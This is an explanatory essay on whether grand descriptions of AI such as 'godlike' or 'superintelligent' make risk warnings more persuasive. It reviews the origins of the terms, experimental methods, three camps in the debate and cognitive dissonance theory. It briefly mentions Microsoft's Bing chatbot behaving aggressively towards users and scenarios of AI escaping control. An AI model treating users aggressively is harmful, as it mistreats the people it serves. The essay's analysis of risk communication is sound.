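# How grandiose or superhuman descriptions of AI affect audience engagement and acceptance of risk messages

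## What counts as a grand description of AI, and what a risk message is meant to change

People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe it as godlike, superhuman or superintelligent. A grand description is wording like this, which presents AI as far above human ability. Such descriptions appear in newspaper essays, company announcements and campaign videos, and the United States government has used them in official correspondence since September 2026. Communicators disagree about how they affect audiences. Some expect people to dismiss a warning phrased this way, some think plain talk of superhuman machines works, and others think grand descriptions advertise the technology.

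Experiments can partly settle the dispute, but they need preparation because a warning about AI contains more than the adjective describing AI, and "works" can mean anything from getting a reader's attention to changing a vote.

### Where the words come from

The idea of superhuman AI is older than the words now used for it. The British mathematician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good's opening sentence makes the survival of mankind depend on building the machine early, and he was not writing a warning. The novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote of "superhuman intelligence"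 and quoted Good's best-known line, that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The current sense of "superintelligence" comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a person at many others. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term to general readers and became a surprise best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher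 of Doomsday* (2015). Applied to AI, the term means a system that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, so a chess program does not qualify even if it beats every human player.

"God-like AI" reached a wide audience in April 2023 through *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, a *Financial Times* essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. Hogarth (2023) used the phrase in place of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any task a human can) because he thought the abbreviation did not convey the enormity of the technology. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it, and he added that nobody had built one yet. When a user reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about the phrase. One called it sensationalist and an easy target for critics, while another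 thought it a short and accurate name for powers that people have always ascribed to gods. Hogarth uses the phrase for AI's promise as well as its threat, writing near the end of the essay about "evangelists of God-like AI" who hope it will solve humanity's biggest problems.

The US government uses a grand description of AI to emphasize its promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (Goel, *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*, 2026). The Straits Times describes the change as part of an attempt to repair AI's poor public image (*Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence'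 term*, 2026). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now (*What's In A Name?*, 2026).

"Super intelligence" now has two meanings. In a federal notice it may refer to quite ordinary software, but in the older sense it refers to hypothetical machines that exceed people across a broad range of tasks, as Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out a few days before the order. Pollsters who ask Americans about superintelligence now probably have to define it in the question.

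### Five features that real warnings mix

Hogarth's essay combines five elements: a claim about AI's capabilities, a claim about the severity of the harm, some attribution of a mind to AI, a degree of certainty and a demand for action. If a reader was alarmed by the essay or dismissed it, we could not tell from the essay alone which element was responsible.

A capability claim is a statement, in plain or grand terms, about how powerful an AI system is or will be. "Better than the best scientists in every field" and "godlike" might describe the same system, so a fair test of the grand wording would change only the wording and keep the system's stated power the same.

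A grand description can also be accurate. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* notes that current AI systems are often far more capable than humans in a narrow domain such as chess, and the Go champion Ke Jie said of the program that beat him in 2017 that "it became like a god of Go". "Superhuman" is literally true of such systems. It is a forecast when it refers to AI that will surpass people at everything, and an exaggeration when it describes a system that only matches them. These uses are easy to confuse. Hogarth called the models of 2023 superhuman at a huge number of tasks, but two of his examples were passing the bar exam and writing 40 per cent of a software engineer's code, which human lawyers and engineers also do.

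A severity claim is a statement about how bad the outcome could be. The most severe claims concern existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Warnings often combine severity and capability claims, but neither requires the other. Hogarth reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, looks forward to "radical abundance" from very powerful AI, which is a large capability claim that involves no harm. Conversely, a fairly modest system might help somebody make a biological weapon.

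Attributing a mind to an AI is a separate matter. Psychologists call the general process mind perception, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) divides what people perceive into agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (pain, pleasure, consciousness). The paper notes that crediting a system with competence or agency does not mean crediting it with feelings. Bostrom's definition also describes competence without attributing feelings. Ordinary prose can still imply a mind, often through the verb. Freire and colleagues give the example of "ChatGPT says", which presents the program as a speaker with intentions, and a phrase like "the AI wants to escape" goes further. The word "godlike" may also imply a mind, since most people know of gods with wills and emotions.

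Degree of certainty includes whether the speaker says "could", "probably will" or "will", and any number they attach. Hogarth writes that God-like AI "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and that its arrival date is exceptionally difficult to predict, but he already demands action in his title.

The table takes a two-sentence warning, invented for the purpose, and changes one feature at a time.

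| Feature changed | Text of the warning |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Companies are building AI as capable as a skilled office worker. It could cause serious harm. |
| Capability | Companies are building godlike AI. It could cause serious harm. |
| Severity | Companies are building AI as capable as a skilled office worker. It could cause human extinction. |
| Mind | Companies are building AI as capable as a skilled office worker. It could come to resent people and cause serious harm. |
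| Certainty | Companies are building AI as capable as a skilled office worker. It will cause serious harm. |
| Demand | Companies are building AI as capable as a skilled office worker. It could cause serious harm. Governments must halt the work now. |

Suppose a researcher shows half of her sample the baseline text and the other half the "extinction" text, and the second group is more concerned. Her result shows the effect of stating a greater harm, but it has no direct bearing on the word "godlike", which appeared in neither text. The two are easy to confuse because people who talk about extinction from AI often also talk about superintelligence, and a headline such as "doom messages work" would cover both.

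Readers don't fully separate how an AI is described from the harm it is said to threaten. Anyone who reads that an AI no better than an office worker could end the human race will either find this absurd or assume that the AI is stronger than described. A careful experimenter therefore asks readers afterwards how powerful, dangerous and mind-like the AI seemed. She can also write four texts instead of two, combining either plain or godlike wording with either serious harm or extinction. This factorial design shows whether godlike wording has a different effect when the threatened harm is extinction. The wording might make extinction easier to believe by describing an AI strong enough to cause it, or it might make the whole message sound like a film.

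### What a message can change

Choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, and in what words, is called framing. A frame can succeed or fail at several points between the first glance and anything a politician would notice:

1. Attention: does the person stop, click, keep reading?
2. Understanding: can she repeat what the message claims?
3. Belief: does she think it true, or at least likely?
4. Concern: does it worry her?
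5. Policy support: would she back a law, a treaty or a pause?
6. Salience: how high does AI rank among the problems she considers important?
7. Action: does she write to a representative, give money, join something, vote differently?

Attention is the easiest effect to observe, and also the easiest to overinterpret. The LessWrong user who reposted Hogarth's essay noted that it had apparently been the most-read story on the newspaper's site, and that it sat near the top of the front page under a very striking picture. Readers may have been drawn in by the word "God-like" or by the picture, and the traffic doesn't show how many of them believed any of the essay.

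People can also understand a risk without feeling concerned about it. In the forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, the writer has heard many logical arguments about the risk and accepts that superintelligence could be destructive, but feels nothing like the fear that a charging lion would produce, and compares such arguments to a dangerous gas with no smell. Stockfish, a chess engine that no human can beat, is often used to illustrate what it is like to face a superior intelligence. The writer understands the example but finds the leap from chess to every human activity laughably unrealistic, so an example can help people understand a claim without making them believe it. This is one person's introspection, and it cannot show how common the gap is.

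Policy support and salience differ mostly in how much they require of people. A respondent can tick "support" beside a proposed pause on AI without giving anything up. Salience involves a trade-off, because if AI moves up someone's list of important problems, another concern such as rent or health care has to move down. A legislator can safely ignore a measure with 70% support if almost nobody ranks it in their top ten. Taking action requires more of people than either support or salience.

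If a message lost one person in five at each of the seven points, and nobody rejoined later, about 21% of the audience would reach the end (0.8⁷). But people do not always go through the points in order. One person may support strict regulation of AI because she fears for her job, without believing in superintelligence, and another may sign a petition because a friend asked. The order is convenient for sorting evidence, but a result at one point is weak evidence about the next.

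### How researchers measure a change

In the simplest design, a before-and-after survey, researchers ask people how worried they are about AI, show them a message, and ask again. If the average on a seven-point scale rises from 4.0 to 4.3, the message may have caused the increase. But respondents may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or thought harder the second time because they had already been asked once. If weeks pass between the two surveys, the news may also have changed their answers.

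A randomised experiment with a control group deals with most of this. A computer randomly assigns each participant to read either the message or, in the control group, nothing or something unrelated. The groups should then be alike on average in everything except what they read, so a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the message. Researchers can combine the two designs by measuring both groups before and after. If concern rises from 4.0 to 4.3 among people who read the warning and from 4.0 to 4.1 in the control group, the warning's estimated effect is 0.2 points rather than 0.3.

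The control group is especially important for claims of backfire, which means that a message moves its audience away from the message's aim, compared with no message. Suppose average concern is 4.0 in the control group, 4.5 among readers of an "extinction" text and 4.2 among readers of a "godlike" text. The "godlike" text raised concern, though less than the "extinction" text did, and it would have backfired only if its average were below 4.0. An experiment that compared only the two warnings could not show whether the weaker one had raised concern or backfired.

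Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect size, usually written *d*:

*d* = (average in the message group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. With averages of 4.3 and 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, *d* is 0.2. If answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who read the message would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels are rough, and a small shift across a whole electorate may matter more than a large one in a small group. For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually report the difference in percentage points instead.

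Detecting small effects requires large samples. With 400 people in each group, an observed *d* of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34. Two wordings of the same warning will often differ from each other by less than either differs from no warning. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between "godlike" and "highly capable" requires roughly 1,600 people per wording. A study with 150 per wording that finds no significant difference therefore provides very little evidence about whether the choice of adjective matters.

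## Three views of what superhuman language does to an audience

Few of the people who argue about grand descriptions of AI have run a controlled experiment. They argue from research on other subjects, from conversations with politicians, or from who profits when AI sounds powerful. Some of them want the public to accept that AI might kill everyone, while others consider this a fantasy and want the public to hear less about it.

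### Audiences dismiss it

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that catastrophic warnings fail. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they want laws that reduce the risk. They expect legislators to side with the technology industry unless voters rank AI high among their problems. Voters currently don't, so somebody has to mobilise them, and the paper argues that talk of extinction is badly suited to this for several psychological reasons.

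One view comes from terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from reminders of their own death by minimising or rejecting them. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to catch people's attention and then put most of them off.

Another is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication. Suppose a measure of AI ability starts at 1 and doubles every six months, reaching 4 after a year. Someone who expects it to gain 3 every year will predict a score of 16 after five years, but the actual score will be 4⁵, or 1,024. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments on the bias from as early as 1975, and a 2021 study that found it even in highly educated people who knew about it. Forecasts of superintelligence often rely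 on this kind of growth, because an AI that helps design its successor speeds up the next round of improvement. People with no intuition for compounding find the forecast unrealistic and dismiss it.

The bias may well explain why few people expect superhuman AI on their own. It explains less well why they would reject a warning about it, because the warning gives the end point and they don't have to extrapolate. Most people accept an astronomer's figure for the distance to a star even though they have no feeling for the number. Readers may also doubt that AI will keep doubling, which is a disagreement about facts that better arithmetic would not settle.

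Trippenbach and colleagues also rely on the self-reference effect: people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. In a typical experiment, people are more likely to recall the word "stubborn" if they judged whether it describes them than if they judged what it means. The paper extends the effect from memory to engagement. Nobody has experienced being "disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines", one of the paper's examples, but any parent can imagine losing a child. Search data are consistent with this contrast. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through all the open letters and summits, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. However, people can remember a message without believing it, just as many remember scenes from *The Terminator* but have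 never worried about robots.

The argument about science fiction bears most directly on grand descriptions. Films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* show audiences machines escaping control, but they also feature charismatic heroes and killer robots, and Trippenbach and colleagues fear that people treat the real warning as fiction too. Comic books call their heroes "superhuman", so the word may encourage this reaction more than "highly capable" would. The argument about death concerns the severity claim instead. If it is right, people would resist a message about extinction even if it described AI in the plainest terms.

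Trippenbach and colleagues answer two objections in footnotes. The first is that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy although no full nuclear war had ever happened. They reply that the danger was not remote from viewers' experience, because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people then alive remembered the firebombed cities of the Second World War. This is a reasonable defence of the self-reference argument, but the film weakens the argument about death, because it reminded viewers of death about as forcefully as a film can and still affected opinion and policy. The second objection is that extinction warnings evidently moved everyone who now works on AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that these people are unusual. Perhaps they are, but a theory would be very hard to refute if it counted everyone persuaded by a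 warning as an exception.

Public opinion doesn't clearly support the argument either. In various polls, a steady 60% or so of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as a sign of failure, since three years of prominent warnings neither raised the figure nor produced a mass movement. But 60% would be surprisingly high if most people were dismissing the warnings. It fits better with people worrying about AI when asked but otherwise being occupied with other problems. The paper also cites surveys in which people consider a catastrophe unlikely, but people can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the warnings.

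The main weakness, which Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that they apply these theories to AI without direct experimental evidence of the mechanisms at work there. They call this application "inferential." When they tested messages in October 2025, existential risk came last of six themes, but the ranking cannot show why people ranked the themes that way.

Some people who talk to the public about AI report the opposite experience. The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, by a former cognitive bias researcher who moved into AI safety, describes the writer's repeated amazement at how easy it is to convince laypeople that self-aware AI with its own goals threatens humanity. Machine learning experts were harder to convince. These are one person's conversations, presumably long and friendly, and readers give a headline much less time.

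Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, which people already care about. The laws that voters would then demand, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm, would also reduce the more extreme risks. They acknowledge that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Soares has a different objection, that people notice when somebody with a much larger fear makes a small request.

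### People respond to plain speech

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written about two and a half months before his book with Yudkowsky came out, Soares (2025) starts from the premise that people are good at reading social cues. He argues that a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches her listeners that the belief is shameful. They are more likely to take the threat seriously if she treats it as obvious and serious. She can also mention the Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and highly cited researchers who see a real problem, and ask a sceptic what he knows that they don't.

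Soares applies the same reasoning to what a speaker asks for. SB 1047 was a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since even the mild bill had been slightly too controversial. But Senator Ted Cruz said that AI regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said that it would entrench the big technology companies. Both spoke of AI as an ordinary young industry, so Soares concluded that the worry about extinction had never reached them. He adds that anyone it did reach might have found it "fishy" that people who expected everybody to die were asking for annual reports. He concedes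 that he and his friend could each fit the episode to what they already thought, so it isn't evidence for either view.

Company executives show the same mismatch. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25% and then stressed the 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The supplement borrows the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to describe such statements, which lack the grief or horror that would normally accompany them. It also reports that many people doubt the executives are serious. That doubt seems natural, because people judge how much danger someone believes in partly by how that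 person behaves, and an executive who gives such odds and goes back to work does not behave like someone who expects a disaster.

Soares's main evidence that blunt statements work is how people responded when he and Yudkowsky asked them to endorse the book. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also reached people such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry through distant personal connections. Almost all of them thought the issue was at least important, and most gave a solid endorsement.

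He acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got a low response rate, and most AI professionals and elected officials declined to comment. The seven security professionals are his best evidence because he can say how many he asked. Five of them praised the book strongly, but even in a random sample of their profession, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 36% and 92%. The sample was not random, and people who agree to read a book about extinction are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues. People can also endorse a book as important without believing the claim in its title.

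The larger problem is that nobody sent a hedged version of the book to a similar group. The endorsements show that prominent readers won't necessarily dismiss someone who makes a very blunt claim, at least when a whole book of argument comes with it. They can't show that bluntness works better than caution, and they are weak evidence of how a voter would react to one headline. Soares most wanted public support from Congress, but at the time of the post, the members who had praised the book privately would not do so in public.

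Soares's best anecdote has a similar limit. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and their boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years. The guests had underestimated the official, but the official already held this belief before the dinner, so plain speech did not persuade anyone there.

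Timing may matter more than courage. According to the If Anyone Builds It supplement, people who said in 2015 that they seriously expected superintelligence to destroy the world got puzzled looks and little sympathy, because nobody had yet seen ChatGPT. The friend who helped draft SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that courage working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023. If the same blunt message failed in 2015 and succeeded ten years later, something other than its bluntness made the difference.

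Other critics accept plain speech but object to sounding certain. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warns that overstated certainty suggests to listeners that the speaker thinks they are stupid, and makes it easy for them to decide that the speaker is stupid instead. Somebody who hears that doom is 99% certain will not wait to hear the assumptions behind the number. A commenter on Soares's post finds it annoying when people present a contested claim as obvious, and recommends telling listeners which claims are harder to accept, since "AI is a huge deal" is easier to believe than "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares replies that by courage he means a message's content, not its tone, and that one can politely tell a senator he doesn't have to agree.

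Another commenter worries about "Pascal's mugging", an argument for acting on a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous. Most people have learned to ignore such arguments, and a warning about extinction can sound like one. Soares blames this on people who think the danger is substantial but say "even if the chance is very small", when they could say that the risk is not tiny.

Another argument for plain speech is that honesty requires it, whether or not it persuades. If a communicator believes that AI will probably kill her audience, they would want to know that she believes it. If she talks about chatbots and homework because those topics poll better, she is steering them towards a conclusion while withholding her main reason for it. On this argument she should tell them what she believes even if they laugh, so no experiment on persuasion could refute the argument. Defenders of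 the jobs-and-children strategy can answer that they sincerely worry about those harms too, and that every speaker has to choose what to stress. This is fair as long as they would answer honestly when asked what worries them most. The duty requires her to say that she expects people to die, but not to use the word "godlike", and it gives people who doubt the claim no reason to repeat it.

### It advertises the technology

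Soares and Trippenbach disagree about how to spread a warning that both accept. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think the warning is itself marketing, whatever the speaker intends. Bender wrote in a social media thread that if AI could take over the world, it "must be something amazing". A warning about a takeover therefore contains a claim that AI is powerful, and a listener can accept that claim while forgetting or discounting the danger.

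*The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers fantasy. They suspect that the numbers appeal to powerful people because these people can picture themselves as heroes saving humanity while ignoring those whom automated systems already harm. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in 2020 because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to footage of a thief.

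The religion scholar Russell Johnson quotes Bender and Hanna in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. They grant that some people who sign public statements about AI risk are sincere, but accuse others, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, of using the supposed danger as "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment. They also write that extinction scenarios make AI seem "godlike". In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, a report on a talk by Bender, Horgan (2026) compares the industry to a protection racket. A public that believes in an all-powerful AI may feel it has to trust the only people who claim to be able to control it.

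Johnson adds that visions of an AI apocalypse make the technology seem inevitable, so some people conclude that they should build it first and keep it in the right hands. He mentions a recent Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. Amazon evidently did not expect the idea of a murderous AI to hurt sales. But the commercial works as a joke because viewers don't believe that Alexa will kill them, whereas a sincere warning is meant to convince them that AI could.

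Bender and Hanna raise a separate concern, that talk of a sentient superintelligence moves the blame from companies to a machine that does not exist. This concern has more to do with attributing a mind to AI than with calling it powerful. In a May 2026 episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted the week before. Their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, pointed out that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons forget that nobody credits a bomb with decisions of its own, so everyone knows that the humans who build and launch it are responsible.

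The Sanders panel is an awkward example for this argument. In a clip the podcast plays, Sanders says that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" are building a runaway train with no brakes, and asks why there has been no pause and no international treaty. He believes the grand description, but he also blames the makers and wants to stop them. Bender acknowledges that one of the panellists also sounds as though he holds the companies accountable, and she considers this part of what makes the message insidious. But if describing AI as a superhuman threat can lead a senator to call for a pause, it doesn't reliably serve the people who want to keep building.

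Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a more general version of the argument in 2021, before ChatGPT. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes him at length. Vinsel argued that some critics accept the industry's picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with risks, as if they take start-ups' press releases and "cover them with hellscapes". He called this criti-hype, criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. His examples include self-driving cars, genetic engineering and cryptocurrencies as well as AI, and he blames academics as much as journalists, because grants are available for studying the dangers of new technologies. When Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris warned that AI's "godlike powers" would master humanity, Vinsel called them "two of the worst thinkers on new technologies", according to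 Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports that he complained again in 2024 that critics prefer studying technologies hardly anyone uses yet to studying ones that are already hurting people.

The term criti-hype is useful for identifying the mistake of repeating a seller's claims about a product's capabilities without checking them. Only some warnings about AI contain this mistake. Good and Bostrom wrote about superhuman machines long before there was a chatbot industry whose press releases they could have turned into warnings. An author who tests a system and finds its capabilities alarming is not repeating hype, even if she ends up agreeing with the company.

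Much therefore depends on how capable AI really is, and Bender and Hanna are open to criticism on this point. They describe chatbots as synthetic text extruding machines and consider superhuman AI a fiction. The review *"The AI Con" Con* replies that their picture of what AI can do would have been accurate enough in 2020 but has not been updated since, and that they admit to not using the technology. This objection has become stronger because AI has improved a good deal since their book came out. Their claim about audiences could still be true, because an accurate warning might also impress investors, just as an accurate report on a new missile might bring in orders.

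The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement suggests that around 2015 talented executives could raise "a few tens of millions of dollars" by saying that AI might end the world. Yudkowsky and Soares's side of the dispute thus agrees with Bender and Hanna that talk of doom has attracted money to AI. However, this is a guess about a few wealthy funders, some of whom may have wanted to pay for safety. Members of the general public can't make investments of that size. A voter who learns that AI is immensely powerful may want to buy it, ban it or have her own country get it first. Over the decades, for example, many people in awe of hydrogen bombs have wanted there to be fewer of them.

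### One scenario, three readings

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI improves itself very quickly, got a lot of attention. Trippenbach and colleagues think it feels unrealistic to people with no intuition for exponential growth, who then dismiss it. The newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, calls it fan fiction that masquerades as serious policy advice and distracts policymakers.

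Soares mentions the scenario because Vance read it. An interviewer later asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Soares was encouraged that Vance was taking the question seriously and no longer treating AI as just another industry. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance was determined to race. Johnson's commentary would predict that determination, with belief in AI's power becoming a reason to own it. So at least one reader in high office took the scenario seriously, but he didn't draw the conclusion that people who warn about AI hope for. A single interview can't show what he would have said if he had never read it.

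### Where the views part

Five questions divide the three views. Experiments and surveys can answer at least part of each.

1. Does the wording itself matter? Soares's argument is about content, so he has little reason to expect "godlike" to do better or worse than a flat statement that AI will surpass people at everything. Bender and Hanna expect the grander word to make AI more impressive. On Trippenbach and colleagues' account, it matters if it reminds people of films. There is also a social possibility. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) observes that the camps in the AI debate use different vocabularies, and associates the "godlike" picture with the doomsayers. A reader who knows this may react to the speaker's camp before she has considered the claim.

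2. Do dramatic warnings backfire? Trippenbach and colleagues write that a movement built around catastrophe could be "even counterproductive", but most of their evidence concerns warnings that achieve little, which is a weaker charge. Soares thinks the cautious messages are the ones that do harm. Bender and Hanna's version of backfire would not show up in a question about worry at all, because people could become more worried and more impressed at once. An experimenter would also have to ask how much they trust AI companies and whether they think anyone can stop the technology.

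3. Why do people reject a warning? They may be defending themselves against fear, they may find superhuman AI implausible, or they may suspect that the speaker doesn't believe it either. Bender and Hanna would add that they may simply be right. The remedy depends on the reason. Somebody who is frightened might need to hear what can be done, and this would do nothing for somebody who thinks the whole story is made up.

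4. Does concern become action? Trippenbach and colleagues see years of concern without a movement, and Soares has private praise from members of Congress who will not repeat it in public. Bender and Hanna worry that the action, when it comes, will be more money for AI laboratories and less help for people like Robert Williams.

5. What makes the claim believable? The candidates are personal relevance, a speaker who acts as if she means it, support from eminent scientists, and events. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* favours events. It names two public sceptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the podcast host Russ Roberts, who became more worried in the period after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users. Marcus gave the companies' hurried releases as a reason, and he still doubted that language models were really intelligent.

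## Cognitive dissonance and ordinary disbelief as reasons for rejecting a warning

People may reject a warning about AI to protect themselves from an uncomfortable thought, or simply because they don't believe an extraordinary claim. The two reasons look much the same from the outside. Communicators who think catastrophic warnings fail tend to favour the first explanation, and often call it cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own behaviour. But the theory's best-known experiment recently failed a very large test, and plain doubt explains much of the same behaviour.

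### How dissonance works

The American psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957. It has four steps:

1. People hold many beliefs, including beliefs about what they themselves do.
2. Two beliefs are dissonant if one of them, taken alone, is a reason to reject the other. The usual example is a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for his health.
3. Dissonance is unpleasant. It grows with the importance of the beliefs that conflict with what he is doing, and shrinks as he finds more beliefs that support it.
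4. The discomfort pushes him to reduce the conflict, and he tends to change whatever is easiest to change.

The third step is roughly a fraction:

dissonance = *C* ÷ (*C* + *S*)

Here *C* is the total importance of the beliefs that conflict with the behaviour, and *S* is the total importance of those that support it. Nobody can measure these weights precisely, but the fraction makes it easier to see how the various ways of reducing dissonance work.

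A frightening warning about AI causes cognitive dissonance only if the reader also holds a belief that connects the danger to her own conduct. Suppose an accountant who likes and pays for a chatbot she uses every day reads that AI may become godlike and kill everyone. She may feel dissonance if she believes her subscription helps to pay for the dangerous research. If she thinks her money makes no difference, she can be terrified and keep subscribing without contradicting herself.

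Suppose she does see the connection. The warning has an importance of 8, and her reasons for using the chatbot add up to 12, so her dissonance is 8 ÷ (8 + 12), or 0.4.

She could accept the warning, stop thinking of AI as a harmless helper, and cancel her subscription or campaign for regulation. Whoever wrote the warning hopes for this, and the theory allows for it, since some smokers do quit, but she would lose a tool she likes.

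Discrediting the speaker is easier for the accountant, because she has never met the scientists and gives up nothing by thinking badly of them. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI, lists several thoughts that serve this purpose: the scientists are in the pay of big technology companies, they belong to a cult, or they want attention. If she believes any of these, the warning loses its weight and *C* falls towards zero.

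She could also trivialise the matter by telling herself that everyone has to die of something and that climate change is more urgent. The warning still conflicts with her behaviour, but if its importance drops from 8 to 3, her dissonance falls to 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. Or she could add a comforting belief, for example that clever people are in charge and will sort it out. If that belief has an importance of 4, her dissonance falls to 8 ÷ 24, or 0.33.

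A survey would detect only some of these reactions. If the accountant discredits the speaker, she will tell a pollster that the claim is false. But if she trivialises the claim or comforts herself, she can still say she is concerned while doing nothing.

Dissonance theory doesn't predict how a reader will resolve her dissonance. If the word "godlike" makes a warning seem more important, it increases the pressure to do something, but she might either cancel her AI subscription or decide the author is a crank. To predict that she will dismiss the warning, we also have to assume that dismissal is her easiest option. That is plausible for a heavy user reading an unknown author. It is much less plausible for someone who has never liked chatbots, because the warning agrees with what she already does.

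The people who build AI have the most to lose by accepting the warning. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, on why he took so long to worry. He found it hard, "in terms of your ego and feeling good about what you do", to accept that decades of his work might be dangerous. His account is candid, but he gave it after changing his mind, when people's memories of their motives are not very reliable. The same difficulty might explain why the former bias researcher who wrote about AI scares found machine learning experts harder to convince than laypeople. But experts also know more about AI, so some of their resistance may come from arguments rather than ego.

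### A famous experiment that did not replicate

Psychologists have mostly studied dissonance by getting people to act against their own views, not by giving them warnings. In the standard experiment, called induced compliance, students write arguments for a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some students that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Students who had no choice can use that as an excuse for what they wrote, so those who chose freely should feel more dissonance and relieve it by deciding that higher fees aren't so bad. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a version with ten students in each group and found an effect of *d* = 2.40, three times the conventional threshold for a large effect.

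Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 participants. They registered their main analyses before collecting data and added a group of students who wrote about other topics. Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline (6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44), but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. Average support for the unpopular policy was 2.60 among students who received the reminder and 2.66 among those simply told to write (*d* = −0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.07).

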